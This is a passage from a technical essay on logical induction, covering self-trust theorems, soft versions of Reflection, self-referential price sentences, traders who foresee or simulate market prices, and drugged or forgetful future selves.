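By the end of day f(n), the trader has seen the later price and sold its share, but it may have to wait until the contract has a definite value, because the contract consists of sentences about a long computation and the deductive process may take years to prove the result. In the meantime, some open worlds are inconsistent with the price the trader saw. If φ's later price was 20 cents, the trader holds 30 cents in cash, but in an open world where the contract pays $1, it is down 70 cents. Before it sold the share, its worst possible loss was 90 cents.

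These worlds play a role similar to that of the bookie's misreadings in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, but in a market the deductive process eventually rules them out by proving what the price was.

The simplest way for the trader to limit its risk is to make one deal at a time. It buys a share, sells a contract, sells the share on day f(n), and then waits for the proof before looking for another gap. It never has more than 90 cents at risk, and if 10-cent gaps keep appearing, its profits grow without limit. Unlimited profit at bounded risk is exploitation, so such gaps can't keep appearing forever in a logical inductor's prices.

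A less patient trader could go broke even if every deal it makes is profitable. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine one that spends $1 every day on something it will sell for $2, but what it buys on day n doesn't sell until day 4n. By day 100, it has spent $100 and received $50 from its first 25 purchases. Its debt keeps growing, so it doesn't exploit anything. A trader can prevent this by keeping to a budget. If its open deals already use up three quarters of the budget, it makes the next one at a quarter of the normal size. This keeps its holdings from ever being worth less than −$1.

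Since a trader's orders can't jump, it also can't buy a full share whenever the gap is above 5 cents and nothing otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues replace the jump with a ramp, the *continuous threshold indicator*:

Indδ(x > y) = 0 if x ≤ y,
(x − y)/δ if x is between y and y + δ,
1 if x > y + δ.

With a threshold of 0.70 and δ = 0.02, the indicator is 0 when x is at or below 0.70, one half at 0.71, and 1 from 0.72 upwards. A trader can multiply its order by such an indicator to buy half a share in a borderline case.

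Garrabrant and colleagues' own proof doesn't make the trader hold the contract until it pays. They first prove that a logical inductor learns its own *current* prices, so that

En(Pn(φn)) ≈ Pn(φn).

So on day f(n), a contract on that day's price of φn costs about as much as a share of φn. The trader can sell its share, buy back the contract, and keep its 10 cents in cash. It no longer holds or owes any shares, so its profit is the same in every open world.

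The rest of the proof uses a general result called Preemptive Learning, which says that if a bundle's price is always going to reach some level eventually, the reasoner can't keep pricing it noticeably below that level on the day it first comes up. Here the bundle is one share of φn bought and one contract sold. It costs about zero on day f(n), so it must already cost about zero by day n. If the bundle is too cheap, a trader can buy it and sell it off gradually as the price rises, without knowing which day is f(n). The condition on how fast f can be computed is still necessary, because a program has to work out on day f(n) which sentence φn the contract is about.

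The argument still involves waiting for proofs, but now in the proof that the reasoner learns her current prices. That proof depends on a trader that buys true sentences about those prices and waits for the deductive process to confirm them. In both versions, the later price must be public when the trader sells, but nobody has to foresee it.

### Trust in particular later prices

To exploit the patient who overreacts, a trader needs a contract that depends on her later price. She thinks her later credence in infection is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.2, but conditional on its being 0.6, her present credence in infection is only 0.5. Suppose she prices bets as a market would. The trader makes two trades today.

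- It buys, for 25 cents, a contract that pays $1 if she has the infection and her later price is close to 60 cents. (Her credence that both are true is 0.5 × 0.5.)
- It sells, for 30 cents, a contract that pays her later price if that price is close to 60 cents, and nothing otherwise. (Her expected payment is 0.5 × 0.60.)

If her later price is 60 cents, the trader sells her an infection share for 60 cents and pays her that 60 cents on the second contract. The share and the first contract cancel out, since both pay $1 if she has the infection and nothing otherwise. If her later price is 20 cents, neither contract pays anything. The trader keeps 5 cents in both cases.

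Van Fraassen's bookie would take the same 5 cents from her. The two contracts have the same payoffs as his conditional bet and side ticket combined, and the sale of the infection share is his third bet. The trader just has to replace "her credence is 0.6" with "her price is close to 60 cents", since its orders can't depend on an exact value.

The theorem that these trades enforce is *No Expected Net Update under Conditionals*. Let w1, w2, … be a sequence of weights between 0 and 1, each given by a formula in the market's prices up to that day, and suppose that a program can write down the formulas in polynomial time. Then

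En(Xn × wf(n)) ≈ En(Ef(n)(Xn) × wf(n)).

Everyone can read the weight wf(n) off the prices on day f(n), but the reasoner may be unable to predict it on day n. If the weight is always 1, the formula reduces to Expected Future Expectations. If it is 1 when the later price is close to 60 cents and 0 when the price is well away from there, the reasoner has to match her present expectation to her later one within that range. The theorem can therefore rule out errors that would cancel out in an overall average.

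One choice of weight gives the theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call *Self-Trust*. Let the weight be the continuous indicator that φn's later price is above some threshold pn. The threshold can itself depend on the market's prices, and the ramp's width δn can change from day to day, as long as it stays above zero. Write In for the indicator Indδn(Pf(n)(φn) > pn), and write 1(φn) for the quantity that is 1 if φn is true and 0 if not. Then

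En(1(φn) × In) ≳ pn × En(In),

where ≳ means that any shortfall on the left approaches zero as n grows.

This follows from the conditional theorem in one step. The left side is roughly the reasoner's expectation of her later price multiplied by In. Whenever In is above zero, the later price is above pn, so the product is at least pn × In. Dividing both sides by En(In) gives the more familiar statement that, on the supposition that she will later give φn a credence above pn, her credence in φn today is at least about pn. Even if she now thinks φn is unlikely, she should be at least about 95 percent sure of it on the supposition that she will later be more than 95 percent sure.

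### From a threshold to a narrow range

Self-Trust sets only a lower limit, whereas van Fraassen's principle requires an exact match. The closest a logical inductor comes to an exact match is a match within a narrow range.

| | Reflection | A logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What it applies to | Any single claim A | A sequence of sentences φ1, φ2, …, written down in polynomial time |
| Later time | Any later time | Day f(n), for a deferral function f |
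| Supposition | The later credence is exactly r | The later price lies in a soft-edged range around r |
| Requirement | The present conditional credence equals r | The present conditional credence ends up within the range as n grows |

To get the match, choose a small number η and let the weight be

wf(n) = Indδ(r − η < Pf(n)(φn) < r + η).

This is the smaller of two ramps, one rising from r − η and the other falling to zero at r + η. The weight is above zero only if the later price lies between those limits. The conditional theorem therefore gives

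(r − η) × En(wf(n)) ≲ En(1(φn) × wf(n)) ≲ (r + η) × En(wf(n)).

Dividing by En(wf(n)) turns the middle term into the reasoner's credence in φn given that her later price will be in the range. This credence must lie within η of r, plus an error that we can try to make small. With r = 0.6 and η = 0.01, for example, it must end up between about 0.59 and 0.61.

Garrabrant and colleagues do a similar division informally, for a bundle of goods that the reasoner will later value at more than 70 cents. But dividing by the weight also divides the error. Suppose the theorem's approximation is off by 0.001 on some day. If the reasoner gives the range a weight of 0.2, her conditional credence can be wrong by 0.005. If she gives it a weight of 0.001, the error after division is 1, which allows any conditional credence. The error shrinks as n grows, but if the weight shrinks just as fast, the theorem never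 limits the conditional credence.

This is because the trader's total profit can be bounded. Suppose that on day n the reasoner gives the range around 0.6 a weight of 2^(−n), and her credence in φn is only 0.2 on the supposition that her later price will fall in that range. The two contracts then earn the trader 0.4 × 2^(−n) dollars, which adds up to no more than 40 cents over all days.

Lewis's bookie could have made up for such small profits by raising the stakes. This trader could likewise buy and sell 2^n of each contract, which would earn it 40 cents a day. But until the deductive process proves what the later price was, there may be an open world in which the price is in the range and φn is false. In that world the trader owes about 60 cents on every contract it has sold, which would put it more than $600,000 in debt on day 20. The possible debt would double every day, so this trader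 doesn't exploit the market, and neither does the one that bought ten times as many shares in each round.

A logical inductor has to trust the later prices that it considers reasonably likely, but its trust in prices that it almost rules out can be badly misplaced. It usually almost rules out any exact price. If its later price might be any of a million fractions between 59 and 61 cents, it may well give each fraction a negligible weight while giving the whole range a weight of 0.5. We can let the range narrow as n grows, provided its weight doesn't go to zero.

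The restriction to sequences also weakens the theorems considerably. If someone violates Reflection about Sunday's rain, van Fraassen's bookie can take her money this weekend. But a logical inductor can violate any of these theorems' conditions on any single day, because no finite set of prices can make a market exploitable. The theorems also add little when the same sentence is repeated every day, since its price converges anyway. They matter most when each day brings a new sentence that won't be settled for a long time, and the reasoner has to price it before she knows how her opinion will change.

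### Sentences about their own later price

Exact Reflection also fails for a reason unrelated to traders. Christensen's example is the claim "I have no degree of belief above 0.90", taken as a claim about tomorrow. If you believe it to degree 0.95 tomorrow, you will have a degree of belief above 0.90, so the claim will be false. Your credence in the claim, conditional on believing it to degree 0.95 tomorrow, should therefore be 0, but Reflection requires 0.95. You can satisfy both Reflection and the probability axioms only by giving zero credence to the possibility that you will believe the claim that strongly.

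A logical inductor handles this example easily. Let the nth sentence be "No price on day f(n) is above 90 cents". A logical inductor prices "1 + 1 = 2" at more than 90 cents from some day on, so all but finitely many of these sentences are false. A calculation can refute each false one, so their prices approach zero. The reasoner also comes to expect that her later price for each sentence will be close to zero. The weight she gives to the supposition that it will be 95 cents therefore approaches zero, and the theorems don't constrain what she believes under that supposition.

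A sentence that mentions only its own later price is harder to deal with. Let φn be true exactly if φn costs less than 50 cents on day f(n). Conditional on any exact price that day, the right credence in φn is 1 if the price is below 50 cents and 0 otherwise, so it never equals the price. Anyone who understands the sentence must therefore violate Reflection at every later price she thinks possible.

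Softened self-trust survives because of how a logical inductor prices sentences about their own prices. If χn is true exactly when its price on day n is below 50 cents, that price approaches 50 cents as n grows. The same holds for any threshold between $0 and $1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result *Paradox Resistance*.

To prove it, suppose the price of χn kept falling to 45 cents. A trader could buy Ind1/n(0.5 > Pn(χn)) shares on day n. It buys nothing at 50 cents or more, and from day 20 it buys a full share at 45 cents. Every sentence it buys is true, so by keeping only one purchase open at a time, it would make 55 cents on each full share and exploit the market. A trader that sells when the price is above 50 cents rules out the opposite error.

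The ramp gets narrower each day, so the price can't stay away from 50 cents by any fixed amount. The argument also works with a ramp of width 2^(−n), or any other positive width that a program can write down in polynomial time, so the distance between the price and 50 cents must become a vanishing fraction of every such width. This is why the traders can't tell which side of 50 cents the price will fall on.

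The same reasoning applies on day f(n) to the sentences φn that mention their own price on that day. Their prices on day f(n) approach 50 cents, and by No Expected Net Update, so do their prices on day n.

We can now compare the softened theorem with a sharp version. Suppose that we replaced the ramp in Self-Trust with a jump at 0.5, which counts 1 if the later price is at least 50 cents and 0 otherwise. The reasoner's credence that the later price will be at least 50 cents is about 0.5, because this is the negation of φn. Her credence that it will be at least 50 cents *and* that φn is true approaches zero, because the two contradict each other. The sharp theorem would therefore require

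0 ≳ 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25,

which is false. With the ramp, the later price is so close to 50 cents that the indicator is almost zero, and both sides of the inequality vanish.

Now consider a soft range from 49 to 51 cents. The reasoner is almost certain that her later price will be inside it, and on that supposition she gives φn a credence of about 0.5, as the narrow-range version of Reflection requires. Garrabrant and colleagues note that she will answer "very low" if asked for her credence in φn given a later credence of *exactly* 0.5, but "roughly 0.5" given a later credence extremely close to 0.5. She trusts her later credence even when she is told it about as precisely as anyone could measure it, and thinks she knows better only when told its exact value.

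*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which studies agents that predict one another, contains a similar paradox but resolves it differently. It uses a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even if the program consults the oracle itself. One program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either answer would be wrong if the oracle always gave it. The oracle can be consistent only by choosing its answer with a fair coin toss, which makes the program's probability of outputting 1 exactly 1/2.

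A logical inductor is deterministic. Its price on day f(n) is a definite fraction, and φn is either true or false. The price looks random only to traders who can't calculate it precisely enough in time.

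## Traders who can foresee or compute the market's prices

The traders of logical induction can't see later prices and have only polynomial time to work out their orders. If we remove either limit, every computable market loses to some trader. We can see why from the sentences χn, each of which is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A logical inductor keeps that price so close to 50 cents that ordinary traders can't tell which side it is on, but a trader can tell if it sees later prices or has time to compute the price exactly.

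### A trader who sees a later price

Suppose a trader's formulas may include one more ingredient, the price that a sentence will have on day f(n). On day n, the trader orders

Pf(n)(φ) − Pn(φ)

shares of φ, and it reverses the trade on day f(n). If the price is going to rise from 40 cents to 70, it buys 0.3 of a share and makes 9 cents. If the price is going to fall from 70 cents to 40, it sells 0.3 of a share and again makes 9 cents. The profit is always the square of the change, so this trader, like Christensen's prescient bookie, makes money whenever a price changes, even for an excellent reason.

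Some digits of π are ones that no ordinary trader can compute in time. For such a digit, a logical inductor prices "this digit is a 7" at about 10 cents, then moves the price to $1 or $0 once the deductive process has produced the answer. About nine in ten of these sentences turn out false. The foreseeing trader gains 1 cent on each false sentence and 81 cents on each true one, an average of 9 cents a sentence, although no ordinary trader could find anything wrong with the market's prices.

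The market could stop these losses by working out every digit before it posts a price, because nothing limits how long it may compute. That wouldn't help with χn, whose truth depends on the price the market chooses.

| Price of χn on day n | Truth of χn | Price on day f(n) | Trader's order on day n | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 cents | True | About $1 | Buy 0.55 of a share | About 30 cents |
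| 50 cents | False | About $0 | Sell 0.50 of a share | About 25 cents |
| 60 cents | False | About $0 | Sell 0.60 of a share | About 36 cents |

The logical induction paper does not prove that this kind of trader can exploit every computable market, but the proof needs only results from that paper. If a computable market isn't a logical inductor, some ordinary e.c. trader exploits it. If it is one, f(n) can be chosen late enough for a program to repeat the market's calculation for day n within f(n) steps. By day f(n), ordinary traders have had time to find out whether χn is true, so the price of χn on that day must approach $1 or $0 as n grows. The price has therefore moved by about 50 cents or more since day n, and the foreseeing trader makes at least about 25 cents on each sentence. It trades one sentence at a time, and at a price of p it buys at most 1 − p shares or sells at most p, so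 it never risks more than p × (1 − p) dollars, which is at most 25 cents. Its gains grow without limit, so it exploits the market.

The continuity rule doesn't prevent this, because the order varies continuously with both of the prices in it. But the later price is close to $1 if today's price is just under 50 cents, and close to $0 if today's price is 50 cents or just over. By using the later price, the trader makes its order jump when today's price reaches 50 cents, which the rule would prevent if the order used only today's price.

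Seeing one day ahead is enough, though the trader must then choose its orders differently. Suppose the market moves χn from just under 50 cents to $1 in 1,000 equal daily steps of $0.0005. If the trader ordered a number of shares equal to tomorrow's price change in dollars, its total profit would be the sum of the squared steps, which is only a fortieth of a cent. So on day m it multiplies that change by 2^m and orders that many shares, up to a limit of one share bought or sold. If the climb starts on day 11 or later, the trader holds a full share throughout and makes the whole 50 cents. In general, this rule misses at most 2^(−m) dollars of the price movement on day m, and these amounts add up to less than $1 over all time.

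Lewis would have dismissed this trader because it knows more than the reasoner about her future beliefs. Even if we allow it that knowledge, every computable reasoner loses to a trader of this kind, so the loss can't distinguish good reasoners from bad ones. For the same reason, the original Dutch book argument needed a proof that people who obey the probability axioms are safe from Dutch books.

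### Prices that never change

Christensen's agent could protect herself from the prescient bookie by obeying Calcification, which forbids her to change any credence. The same policy wouldn't protect a market, because ordinary e.c. traders exploit any market that posts the same prices every day.

Any computable market can be exploited by one of two kinds of trader. The argument is adapted from the one Garrabrant and colleagues use to show that convergence has no computable deadline. If some theorem costs less than $1, a trader can buy a share of it every day. If some sentence that isn't a theorem costs $1, a trader can sell a share of it every day. The seller never loses, since it receives $1 per share and owes at most $1, and it gains $1 a day in the worlds where the sentence is false, which the axioms never rule out. A market safe from both traders would have to price every theorem at exactly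 $1 and everything else lower. If such a market were computable, a program could decide whether any sentence is a theorem by computing its price, but no program can decide this for arithmetic.

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a forum post, proves the same for every fixed price list, including those that no program can compute. The proof arranges sentences in levels. Level m contains 2^m sentences, which are like the possible first m digits of an unknown string of zeros and ones. The axioms prove that exactly one of them is true, but not which one. The prices on each level must add up to $1, or a trader could exploit the market by buying or selling the whole level. At least one of the 1,024 sentences on level 10 therefore costs at most 1/1,024 of a dollar.

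The trader works through all the sentences, each day selling the shares it bought the day before and spending $1 on the next sentence. Because the prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, so it never risks more than $1. When it reaches the cheap sentence on level 10, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares, which pay at least $1,024 if the sentence is true. The possible gains are larger at higher levels.

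The post originally built the levels from statements about the consistency of increasingly strong theories. A commenter pointed out that some combinations of these statements are impossible, since the consistency of a stronger theory implies that of a weaker one. The commenter suggested using self-referential sentences instead.

This result implies that a market that posted a logical inductor's limiting prices every day would not itself be a logical inductor. This is odd because a logical inductor's price for each sentence converges to its limiting price, and the limiting prices obey the axioms of probability. The post cited this as a sign that the criterion is too strong and proposed two ways to weaken it.

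The first proposal is to count a trader's unlimited gains only if the worlds where it makes them have positive probability under some suitable measure. The trader above makes its gains in a world picked out by an infinite string with no finite description, and it may be unreasonable to require a market to be protected against such a world. The second proposal is to require that the trader's possible wealth tbe not just unlimited but tend to infinity. In the world where this trader does best, it is $1 down on most days and only occasionally far ahead.

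The reply argued that the second proposal wouldn't protect fixed prices from exploitation either. Another trader could look for sentences φ1, φ2 and so on such that the first n of them joined by "and" cost at most 2^(−n) dollars. For each n, it would spend 2^(−n) dollars on that combination, getting at least one share each time and spending no more than $1 in all. If the sentences were all true, the value of its holdings would grow by at least $1 with every purchase and never fall back. If a sentence it had chosen turned out to make the combinations too expensive, it could sell back the affected shares for what it paid, because the prices never change.

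The result seems to do little to undermine the criterion. No program can compute the limiting prices, so no computable reasoner could post them. Both traders also rely on getting their money back in full, which isn't guaranteed in a market whose prices may fall overnight. And traders could exploit a market with fixed prices because it never learned anything, even if it had self-trust. If it correctly predicted that its prices would never change, today's price would always equal its expected later price.

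### A trader who runs the market's program

A trader that cannot see the future can instead compute the market's prices if it has enough time to run the market's own program. On day n, it computes the exact price of χn, then buys one share if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. It gains at least 50 cents on each sentence, and by trading on one sentence at a time it exploits the market.

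This is the jumping strategy that the continuity rule was supposed to exclude. The rule doesn't apply here because the trader compares the price with 50 cents in its own calculations, then submits an order to "buy one share" or "sell one share" that contains no price. So the continuity rule protects a market only from traders who can't compute its prices.

Two conclusions follow that Garrabrant and colleagues don't state. First, every computable market loses to some computable trader, because the simulating trader is a program. Second, no logical inductor's prices can be computed in polynomial time. If a market's program could compute the price of χn in polynomial time, the simulating trader would be efficiently computable, so the market wouldn't be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues don't specify their algorithm's running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm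 lists traders and tries out prices. By this argument, no ordering could make it polynomial.

We could add this trader to the list of traders and so build a stronger market that resists it too. But the stronger market has a different program and its own version of χn, and a trader that runs that program will exploit the new market. No computable market can resist all computable traders. Without the time limits in the standard construction, the market might wait forever for an order that never came. A market with a hypothetical device for telling which programs halt could resist every computable trader, but it wouldn't be computable itself.

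### Averaging a weak market with a strong one

The forum post *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* uses a similar idea to answer Sam Eisenstat's question of whether averaging the prices of two logical inductors that receive the same proofs always produces a logical inductor. The corresponding question about the probability axioms is easy, because if two sets of credences obey the axioms, their average does too.

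For logical inductors, the answer is no. The first market in the counterexample can be any logical inductor over Peano arithmetic. Let χn be a sentence about this market's prices, and let f(n) be the time it takes to compute the market's price for χn on day n. The second market is built by the usual construction, except that it can't be exploited by any trader whose running time is polynomial in f(n) instead of n. These traders include all the ordinary e.c. traders, so the second market is also a logical inductor. They also include traders with enough time to run the first market's program and find out whether χn is true, so the second market's prices for these sentences approach $1 or $0, while the first market's approach 50 cents.

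| | χn true | χn false |
|---|---|---|
| First market's price | About 50 cents | About 50 cents |
| Second market's price | About $1 | About $0 |
| Average price | About 75 cents | About 25 cents |
| Order that exploits the average | Buy one share | Sell one share |
| Gain once the sentence is settled | About 25 cents | About 25 cents |

An ordinary e.c. trader can exploit the average. It doesn't have time to run either market's program, but it can infer what the second market has computed from whether the average price is closer to 75 cents or to 25. It then trades one sentence at a time and gains about 25 cents on each.

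The example needs two markets of very different strength. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* asks, without answering, whether averages would be safe if each market also had to resist traders who could see the other's prices. A commenter on the post asked the same question about the limiting prices of logical inductors. Not every average of those can be the limit of a logical inductor, because there are uncountably many ways to weight an average but only countably many computable markets. This argument doesn't settle the case where a program can compute the weights.

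### Slower traders

Logical inductors still exist when the traders are made weaker, because the construction needs only a way to list the traders and a deductive process. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that a stricter time limit would just produce "dumber" inductors.

For example, traders with exponential time could compute the digit of π in position 2^n on day n, so a market that resisted them would have to bring its price for "that digit is a 7" close to $1 or $0. If polynomial-time programs have no shortcut to these digits, an ordinary logical inductor can leave the price at 10 cents until a proof settles the question.

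Garrabrant and colleagues don't work out how a stricter limit would affect self-trust, but their definitions suggest an answer. The self-trust theorems cover only sentences that traders can write down in time. Suppose traders have n² steps on day n, and the nth sentence, φn, is n³ symbols long. No trader can place an order for φn on day n, so on every day n the market could price φn at 10 cents when its expected later price is 90 cents, and no trader could profit from the gap that day.

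Such a gap couldn't last long, because the traders' time limit grows. On day n² they have n⁴ steps, which is more than enough to write down a sentence of n³ symbols. If φn still cost 10 cents that day and the contract on a later price still cost 90, a trader could buy the share and sell the contract. So a stricter limit delays self-trust for sentences that take longer to write down, and removes it only for sentences that traders never have time to write down.

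The choice of day matters much less with a polynomial limit. If a program can write down φn in polynomial time, it can also do so for the sentence numbered n². A logical inductor must therefore price that sentence well by day n rather than day n². A quadratic limit doesn't guarantee this, because writing down the sentence numbered n² could take n⁴ steps.

The proofs would also need changes. The trader that makes prices converge must repeat all its earlier orders in each new one, so if writing the sentence alone takes n² steps, the trader may need n³. That is still polynomial, but under a quadratic limit the trader would work only for sentences that take less time to write than the limit allows.

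Another way to weaken the traders is to hide the prices from them. In a variation that Garrabrant and colleagues suggest but don't develop, traders receive random answers instead. If φ costs 70 cents, a trader who asks about φ gets "true" with probability 0.7 and "false" with probability 0.3. The market must then be one that these traders almost surely fail to exploit. Random answers could replace the continuity rule. A trader who asks three times and buys only if every answer is "true" will buy with probability p³ when the price is p dollars. That probability barely changes between 49 and 51 cents, so the trader can't reliably act on whether the price is above or below 50 cents.

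### Every logical inductor as a market of traders

The standard construction starts with a crowd of traders and finds prices they can't exploit. Conversely, for any logical inductor, however its program works, there is a market containing all the e.c. traders in which its prices balance supply and demand.

The representation starts with one trader, T, who fails to exploit the prices, and adds a second trader, M, who always takes the other side of T's orders. If T buys three shares, M sells three, so their orders cancel out and the market balances. But their orders would cancel out at any prices, including prices that T could exploit, so the representation is still incomplete.

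M still needs a budget. T doesn't exploit the prices, so its possible gains stay below some amount. Since M's losses are T's gains, M can trade forever with a budget larger than that amount. If T did exploit the prices, its possible gains would have no limit, and M would eventually run out of money whatever its budget.

The argument extends to all the e.c. traders together if we give them budgets and weights as in the standard construction, which limits their combined possible losses. M then takes the other side of their combined order. If their combined possible gains had no limit, the combined trader would exploit the prices, and the standard construction rules this out only for the market it builds. For an arbitrary logical inductor, we must also choose weights small enough that the traders' possible gains add up to a finite amount. Such weights exist because each trader's possible gains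 are limited, but there may be no program that finds them.

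## Drugged, forgetful and mistaken future selves

Reflection gives absurd advice to anyone who expects to take LSQ, the drug that makes people 0.99 sure they can fly. A logical inductor also has to trust its later prices, at least roughly and in the long run, so it may seem to face the same problem. To test this, we need a version of the drug that affects mathematical opinions. Let φn be the sentence "the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 7". Suppose, as before, that one in ten of these sentences is true and that no e.c. trader can pick out the true ones. A reasoner will price each sentence at about 10 cents when sober and at 99 cents when drugged.

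### One drugged day

Suppose she takes the drug only on day 23. A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on only finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a reasoner who prices every sentence at zero on day 23, even "1 + 1 = 2". Pricing φ10 at 99 cents is a much smaller mistake, and a trader can make only a bounded profit from it.

The criterion also gives her no guidance about the drug in advance. Only 22 days come before day 23, and nothing she does on those days can make her exploitable. If she is certain on day 10 that she will price φ10 at 99 cents on day 23, she may still sell it for 10 cents, or she may immediately raise her price to 99 cents, as Reflection requires. The same is true for any particular future day, because only finitely many days come before it. A logical inductor therefore escapes the absurd advice about LSQ only because the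 criterion gives no advice about any single drugged day.

### Every hundredth day

Now suppose she takes the drug on every hundredth day, forever. One trader sells her a share of that day's sentence for 99 cents, waits until the deductive process settles the digit, and then sells another on the next drugged day. It keeps the 99 cents nine times in ten and loses a cent the other time, so its average gain is

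0.9 × 0.99 − 0.1 × 0.01 = $0.89.

These gains grow without limit while the possible losses stay bounded, so the trader exploits the market. The reasoner is therefore not a logical inductor, and the self-trust theorems don't require her to trust her drugged prices.

Another trader buys a share from her for 10 cents the day before she takes the drug and sells it back to her for 99 cents the day after. Van Fraassen's bookie does much the same to someone who is certain she will take LSQ. The agent could stop the trader by trusting her drugged self and charging 99 cents on sober days too, but then the waiting trader would make even more money.

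| Sober price | Drugged price | Buying sober, selling drugged | Selling at 99 cents and waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 99 cents | 89 cents for certain | 89 cents on average, on drugged days |
| 99 cents | 99 cents | Nothing | 89 cents on average, on every day |
| 10 cents | 10 cents | Nothing | No sales |

The agent is safe from both traders only if she stops making the mistake. A classical bookie can't use the waiting strategy, because he might lose on any given sentence and a Dutch book must guarantee a win. So he can't use bets to distinguish an agent who trusts a drugged self from one who trusts a sober self.

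Taking the drug less often, say only on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, wouldn't protect her, because there would still be infinitely many drugged days. An irregular schedule wouldn't help either, since a trader can recognise a drugged day by its prices. The drugged prices could go undetected only if they were mixed with 99-cent prices that she had good reasons for. Suppose one in twenty of her 99-cent prices came from the drug and no program could tell which. About 94.5 percent of the sentences she priced at 99 cents would then be true, instead of 99 percent, and a trader that sold her shares in all of them would still gain more than 4 cents a share on average.

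### A forecaster with the same fault

A logical inductor can, however, learn to distrust someone else who makes this mistake. Suppose a separate program, the forecaster, picks an arithmetical sentence in polynomial time each day and announces a credence of 0.99 in it. Only one in ten of these sentences is true.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices for such a sequence are *unbiased*, meaning that the difference between its average price for the forecaster's picks so far and the proportion of them that are true keeps returning to zero. The average price therefore keeps returning to about 10 cents. The theorem also applies separately to the even days, the odd days, and any other endless selection of days that an e.c. trader could make. If one in ten picks is true in every such selection, the individual prices approach 10 cents, which rules out prices that average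 10 cents by staying at 5 cents on even days and 15 on odd days.

The difference may not stay near zero, because a forecaster's record can keep rising and falling forever. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with sentences that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where a single far-off digit settles each block. Suppose the sentences in a block are all true if its digit is a 7 and all false otherwise. Each block is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones together, so at least 90 percent of the forecaster's picks so far are true after a true block, and at most about 10 percent are after a false one. Anyone who judged the forecaster by its overall record would sometimes find it excellent.

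The difference converges to zero instead of continuing to swing if a polynomial-time program has time to work out how each pick turned out before the next one arrives. The blocks don't leave enough time, because a thousand picks may arrive before anyone has computed the digit they all depend on. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also consider selections of days far enough apart for each answer to be computed before the next pick. If one in ten picks is true in every such selection, the inductor's prices still approach 10 cents.

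If the forecaster's announcements take a long time to compute, the inductor may not know in time what it will announce. It can still have a conditional opinion. Let Gn be the sentence "the forecaster gives φn a credence of 0.99", and consider a bundle containing one share of "φn and Gn", minus a tenth of a share of Gn. The bundle is worth 90 cents if the forecaster backs a truth, −10 cents if it backs a falsehood, and nothing otherwise. If one in ten of the sentences it backs is true, however a trader selects them, these values average out to zero. A theorem about bundles then gives

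Pn(φn & Gn) ≈ 0.1 × Pn(Gn).

So the inductor's credence in φn, given that the forecaster will be 0.99 sure of it, approaches 0.1, as long as the inductor doesn't come close to ruling out that announcement. In the terms of Distorted Reflection, the expected error D is 0.89, which is also the waiting trader's average profit. The inductor gets its estimate of the forecaster's reliability from the forecaster's record, while an agent who uses Briggs's formula has to supply her own.

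### Which later prices are hers

The reasoner who takes the drug every hundredth day could apply these results to herself. If she leaves out the drugged days and renumbers the rest, her sober prices may form a logical inductor. Her drugged prices then serve as an unreliable forecaster's announcements, which she learns to discount to about 10 cents.

This is legitimate because the self-trust theorems concern the later output of a particular program. If a drug or a hardware fault makes her announce a price that the program wouldn't have produced, the theorems don't apply to that announcement. They require her to trust the results of continuing her present method of reasoning, and she may well doubt that tomorrow's opinions will come from that method.

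Trust of this kind doesn't depend on Conditionalization. A reasoner's price may change just because she calculates for longer, without any evidence E that she could have conditionalized on. Unlike Lewis's bookie, the traders who enforce self-trust don't need to know her update rule. Self-trust can therefore constrain someone who hasn't decided how she will respond to what she learns, and van Fraassen thought such a person could be rational. Richard Jeffrey had defended a similar freedom in his "radical probabilism", which holds that people may reasonably change their opinions without becoming certain of any new evidence.

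It can be hard to say whether a later opinion comes from the same method. Briggs imagines an agnostic considering a doctorate at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists about belief. The agnostic expects to leave with credence 0.9 that God exists. Briggs thinks the agnostic should trust that later credence if the university would teach her to gather evidence she now misses, but needn't if it would ruin her standards. If it would do some of both, she should correct for the damage.

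A track record can't help her choose between these descriptions if nothing ever settles the question. The unbiasedness theorems cover only sentences that the axioms prove or refute, so an inductor needn't learn any particular discount for an outsider's opinions about undecided sentences. The self-trust theorems do cover undecided sentences, because a trader can buy a share and later sell it back without waiting for a proof. On a question like God's existence, much therefore depends on whether the graduate counts as the student's later self or as somebody else, and a trader's profits can't determine which.

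### Certainty today or reliability later

Qualified Reflection, the version that Briggs derives from the axioms, applies only if the agent is certain today that she will conditionalize on true evidence. The self-trust theorems apply only if her prices, including the later ones, in fact resist exploitation, but she needn't have any opinion about whether they do.

Either condition can hold without the other. Suppose someone secretly drugs a reasoner every hundredth day, but she is certain that no one will. If she also meets Briggs's background assumptions, Qualified Reflection requires her to trust her later credences. The traders' theorems don't require this, because her prices are exploitable whether or not she suspects anything.

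Now suppose nobody ever drugs her, but every day she gives credence 0.05 to the claim that she will price φn at 99 cents tomorrow. Qualified Reflection doesn't apply to her, because she has some doubt about her future reasoning. But every day a trader can sell her a share in that day's claim for 5 cents, and running her program will eventually refute each claim. A logical inductor therefore has to lose this suspicion.

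Briggs holds that self-doubt is reasonable whenever incoherence is likely. A logical inductor can't keep having good reason to expect the same detectable fault in itself, because a reasoner who kept committing that fault wouldn't be a logical inductor. Being a logical inductor is a much stronger condition than a person could hope to meet, and she could never verify that she met it, since it concerns infinitely many days. She can, however, check whether she has the certainty Briggs requires by consulting her own opinions.

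### Forgetting

Forgetfulness is another reason to distrust one's later self, as it was for the person eating spaghetti. In a market, suppose the deductive process proves a new theorem ψn on each day n, and the theorems are easy to write down. The reasoner prices ψn at $1 that day, but by day 2n she has forgotten the proof and would sell a share for 10 cents. A trader can buy it and make 90 cents at once, because ψn is already true in every open world.

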